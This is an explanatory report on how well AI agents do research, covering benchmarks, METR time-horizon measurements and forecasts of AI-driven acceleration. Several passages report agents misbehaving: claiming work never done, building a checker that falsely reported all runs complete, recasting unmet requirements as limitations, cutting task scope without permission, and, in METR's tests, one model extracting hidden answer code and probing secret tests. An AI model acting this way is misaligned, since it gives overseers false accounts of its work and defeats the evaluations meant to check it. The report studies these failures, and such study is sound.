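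The scaffold might also have limited the model's performance. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers had given Claude Fable 5 the pilot runs' logs to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples. However, a similar OpenClaw set-up with an older Claude model had built and released a phone app by itself, so the scaffold could support a long engineering project.

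Kirgis and colleagues also gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and API budgets. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the PDF and sent the agent back to work. Like the Claude agent, it ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and handed in a draft with badly formatted figures. This time the agent had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset with a natural shift in the data, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

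The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Claude alone caused the failures, but it covered only one of the two questions, and the team spent less time preparing the Codex scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues plan follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Fifteen problems from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that includes some of these newer models. The team asked ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems are mostly in physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing, with a few in machine learning for science. In about half, the agent has to improve a method. The others are exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma stops making correct predictions.

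The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction, and every condition that the paper it writes must meet. It has no time limit, and if it stops early, the evaluators relaunch it up to five times. A judge model then checks that the work is honest, that all the required files are there, and that the agent's paper meets the scientist's standard. A submission is valid only if it passes every item in all three checks.

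Nine agents produced 135 submissions, and none was valid. The judge failed 114 of them on honesty alone.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Submissions passing all integrity items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
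| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The zero partly reflects the strict scoring. An agent that had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions would meet all of them only 21 per cent of the time. Many submissions also failed on paperwork. In 128 of them, the required files or records were inadequate, for example because the agent had not written a plan before the experiments or had not logged each run. The judge found missed scientific targets in fewer submissions, 83, though that is still well over half of the total. No human scientist has attempted the tasks, so there is no human baseline to show how hard it is to meet every condition.

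The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also finished first. Lee and colleagues had it grade every submission four times and used the majority verdict. Repeated grading reduces random error, but it wouldn't remove a bias towards Astra's own work. Such a bias could inflate Astra's lead, though it can't explain why Astra gave all its own submissions failing grades too.

The integrity results seem hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in Claude Opus 4.8's logs. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught every case. *Into the Unknown*, however, reports that all 15 submissions from the same model failed the integrity check.

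Different definitions explain some of this. Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to mislead, while a submission to *Into the Unknown* can fail because its paper and code don't match, which may be carelessness. But the judge also found that 9 of the 15 Opus 4.8 submissions claimed work that was never done.

Even a false claim of that kind can start with a programming mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a completion checker that used the script's list instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews.

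Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions from an earlier set of 105. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement and wrote it up as a limitation instead of fixing it, much as the TabPFN agent had done. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission. For each agent, they found no meaningful link across the papers it attempted between how long it worked and how many items it passed.

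### Requests from the middle of a project

Researchers often ask an agent for something smaller than a whole paper, such as repairing a script or adding a table, and expect it to respect their earlier decisions. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds 75 tasks from such requests, using recorded sessions in which researchers worked with agents on their own projects.

Each task starts from the project folder, restored to its exact state at the time of the request, including old drafts and failed attempts. The agent gets this folder, the request and a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average. A judge model, GLM-5.3, then checks the work against a hidden list of yes-or-no items, about 16 per task and 1,173 in total. The agent passes a task only if it passes every item.

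Each model made three attempts per task. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2 per cent of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9 per cent, while the other five models passed between 25.8 and 39.6 per cent. All seven passed 80 to 93 per cent of individual items. In 47 of its 76 failed attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one or two items.

An attempt that fails only a few grading items can still produce an invalid result. In one task, the agent had to repair a training program that had stopped working. Two attempts got it running again, but one passed all 20 items and the other only 16. The second had changed how the program handled coordinates, labels and losses, so it was no longer training the method described in the reference paper. A test that checked only whether training resumed would have passed both attempts.

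Lin and colleagues measured how much such details matter by rescoring the same work with fewer items. When they counted only the current request and general professional standards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69 per cent of tasks. When they also counted earlier decisions and requirements in the project's files, the pass rates fell to 40.0, 31.6 and 28.4 per cent respectively.

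They divided the items into seven stages of research. Averaged over all the models, agents passed every item on running experiments in 57 per cent of tasks. The figure was 59 per cent for designing experiments, 71 for writing code and 86 for preparing data and software. The scoring explains part of these gaps, because a task has about two items on data and software but more than six on design, and each extra item is another chance to fail. It can't explain them fully, since coding has slightly more items per task than design and a higher score.

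### Zero per cent and 66 per cent

The top score is 0 per cent on *Into the Unknown* and 66 per cent on ARE-bench. These results are broadly consistent, because *Into the Unknown* requires a complete paper that meets every condition, while ARE-bench tests a single step in a project that a person is directing. GPT-6 Astra passed 84 per cent of the scientists' conditions in *Into the Unknown*, excluding integrity, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 93 per cent of the items in ARE-bench. Agents in both meet most of what people ask for but miss something that matters. Similarly, agents in the shadow evaluations did a lot of competent work on badly chosen experiments.

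The benchmarks agree less about where the difficulty lies. Kirgis and colleagues found that engineering was the part agents could do, while running experiments was among the hardest stages in ARE-bench for every model. However, the standards differ, because an agent in a shadow evaluation could set up its own experiments and only had to get them working, whereas an agent in ARE-bench has to run them in someone else's unfinished project without breaking earlier agreements. The ARE-bench average also includes several weaker models. For the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, design was slightly harder than running experiments, with pass rates of 73 and 77 per cent.

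Newer models are better at this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, passed 60 per cent of the non-integrity items in *Into the Unknown*, and Opus 5.5 passed 80 per cent. The two rejected papers may therefore understate what the best agents could do by October 2026. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 75 per cent of the same items, still repeated most of the earlier mistakes on the TabPFN question.

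In all three tests, a person supplied the question or the request. The AI Scientist-v2 and Zochi had more freedom, starting from a broad theme and working out the question themselves. But people chose which of the AI Scientist-v2's ideas to pursue, and the claim that Zochi worked independently comes from its developer. There is still little evidence about how well an agent chooses a question when nobody filters its ideas.

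## What do these results imply for the pace of AI research?

Forecasters often use benchmark scores to predict how fast AI companies will improve their models. If agents can do a day of research engineering in an hour, a company with thousands of them should develop better models sooner, and those models should make better research agents.

This inference depends on several assumptions. The agents must have earned their scores without leakage or reward hacking. Their skill must carry over to the company's own code and to much larger models. The work they speed up must take up much of researchers' time, and people must be able to use the results as fast as they arrive. There must be enough improvements left to find. If any of these assumptions is false, scores can rise a lot while research speeds up only a little. In the shadow evaluations, for instance, agents did the engineering without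 help but wrote papers that the original authors rejected.

### The work that doesn't speed up

Suppose a share *p* of a project's time goes to work that agents do *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the learning-rate project takes ten days, six might go to writing, running and debugging code, and four to choosing the question and judging the results, so *p* is 0.6. If agents do their part ten times as fast, it takes 0.6 days instead of six, and the whole project takes 4.6 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. If the agents were infinitely fast, the other four days would remain, and the project would go 2.5 times as fast.

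When agents are already ten times as fast, making them faster therefore saves little time, and giving them more of the work saves more. If they also did half of the remaining four days' work ten times as fast, the project would take 2.8 days, a 3.6-fold speed-up.

Speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only so much, because the other parts still take as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a rule about computers with several processors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a textbook case at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

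Asking researchers how they spend their time now can easily give the wrong value of *p*, because speeding up some tasks increases the share of time spent on the rest. In the example, the four unassisted days make up 40 per cent of the original project but 87 per cent of the faster one. OpenAI expects the same shift, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort.

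### Scarce processors, review and cheap experiments

The formula treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but agents can make it longer. If a company already uses all its processors, writing code ten times as fast doesn't let it run ten times as many experiments. OpenAI's processors seem to be in demand. When the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the models' share of processor time in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed time.

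Better-chosen experiments might reduce the need for processors. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes their results as inconclusive.

Someone also has to check what the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. If review added one day to the learning-rate project, the speed-up would fall from 2.2 times to 1.8 times.

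The formula can also give too low a figure, because it leaves out work that wasn't worth doing before. Few people would have run all 700 of the experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch by hand, since 97 per cent produced nothing useful, but agents made them easy enough to try. Surveys can give too high a figure if they ask how long a person would have needed to produce everything the agents made, because that includes a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this doesn't mean that research went eight times as fast.

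Some of the benefits don't show up in either measure. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over this troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions so it could improve other systems.

### Three time horizons for one model

Another way to forecast progress is to measure how long a task agents can complete. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times people on a set of software tasks, gives the model the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to length. A horizon of 16 hours means the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on a task that takes a person two working days, which doesn't show that it can work reliably for two days.

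Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete, known as their time horizon, doubles roughly every four months. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would reach at least 128 hours, or just over three working weeks. But METR has few tasks long enough to check this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the result on one task changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

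When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimated horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
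|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

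METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which came later. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* instead estimates that Astra can do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. The team behind the post had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, so this ability has grown faster than they expected. But Astra has nearly saturated their tests too, and minutes of unwritten reasoning can't be compared with hours of software work.

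### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's "research intern" still needs people to define its tasks. The company's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). In the learning-rate example, such a system would take over some of the four days of work that agents left untouched.

OpenAI itself judged that it had reached the intern goal. Part of its evidence came from an AI classifier that examined researchers' sessions with coding agents, classified whether the agents had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. The published success rates exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

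By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at API prices. These figures measure usage rather than useful output, since an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed fix still counts as a full agent-workday.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how the work is divided between people and AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or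 above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* how Anthropic produced the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation. Because the raters and the system they rated came from the same family, they may share blind spots about what counts as leading the work.

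Even if the ratings are right, the index can't provide the formula's inputs. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of working time. Research would be 1.35 times as fast if Claude did that work instantly and sped up nothing else, but 1.8 times as fast if it only doubled the speed of the 90 per cent in which it at least collaborates. A large rise in the share that Claude leads could therefore have less effect than a modest improvement in the rest.

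### Is Anthropic developing models twice as fast?

As of September 2026, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its research pace. The company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR published an outside estimate on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after interviewing staff and examining data on training, computing and unreleased models. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular gives the main figures in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration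 was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

This is better evidence than hours of agent use because it measures how quickly the models improved, which already reflects any delays from review or scarce processors. METR found that growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. If AI use accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it had been. Researchers were still using Claude mainly as an assistant, so research can speed up a good deal before agents work on their own.

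The estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where agents probably improve fastest. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison, which would make the later rate look high. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

METR's result doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's position in September, because its interval includes both 1.5 and 2, and METR had data for several more weeks. According to Mowshowitz, results from unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish,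 a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and promised the company's own analysis.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and broad questions. Someone who codes 12 times as fast may also still wait as long as before for a training run.

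### When could the acceleration sustain itself?

A company could double its pace of research once and then stay at that speed. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, each improvement has to make the next ones come faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They prefer that term to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback from models to research and others use only for full automation.

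In their model, better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which in turn produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of model capability;
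- the capability points gained from a given proportional rise in efficiency.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return on research effort is 1. They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by more than 1 per cent, or more than about 15 per cent per point.

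Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as the gain over the 16 ECI points since early 2025, when studies hadn't shown a clear benefit. On that basis, effort rose by roughly 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09), which is below the threshold. The true figure was probably lower, because engineers tend to overestimate their gains and their labour is only part of research.

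The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate 9 per cent, but they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI increased the share of its research computing used for coding agents 100-fold in six months. In that case, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

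Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough is therefore tentative. It is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can double the pace of research without making each later improvement come faster than the last. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The fast and slow forecasts

AI Futures expects this kind of acceleration soon, and its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has AI research producing superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz says that METR's estimate is several months ahead of that timeline and that a naive extrapolation gives less than a year until AI can fully automate its own improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that a system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028.

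The strongest evidence for the fast view is that progress has already been faster than some careful predictions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Agents also seem to be getting better at the part of research that limits the speed-up in the formula. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. That comparison covers individual decisions, so it doesn't show that Claude can choose a good question and pursue it for months.

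People who expect slower progress point to limits that could stop the acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that agents can cheaply improve prompts, scaffolds and the like by trying many changes. Pre-training is harder to improve because testing whether a change works at scale takes a long, expensive run. Some of the easier improvements also have low ceilings. A kernel that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it. Some better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they pay off, so a company short of processors couldn't benefit from them right away.

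Agents might also get much better at tasks with a clear score while improving slowly elsewhere. Benchmarks would then exaggerate progress towards systems that can do most human work. Ramez Naam bases his argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) on results from OpenAI's real research tasks, which he reads as flat. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition, and the institute thinks recent results show that its median expert is underestimating progress. The forecast is about general ability, so it doesn't rule out a large speed-up in AI research before then.

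The two sides disagree partly about which models to count. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking at the public record could see a jump at Claude Mythos Preview but no lasting change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't check those models' results.

Researchers also disagree about whether more research labour helps when computing is scarce. A company could test this by randomly giving some teams more agents and others more processors, then comparing their progress. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.
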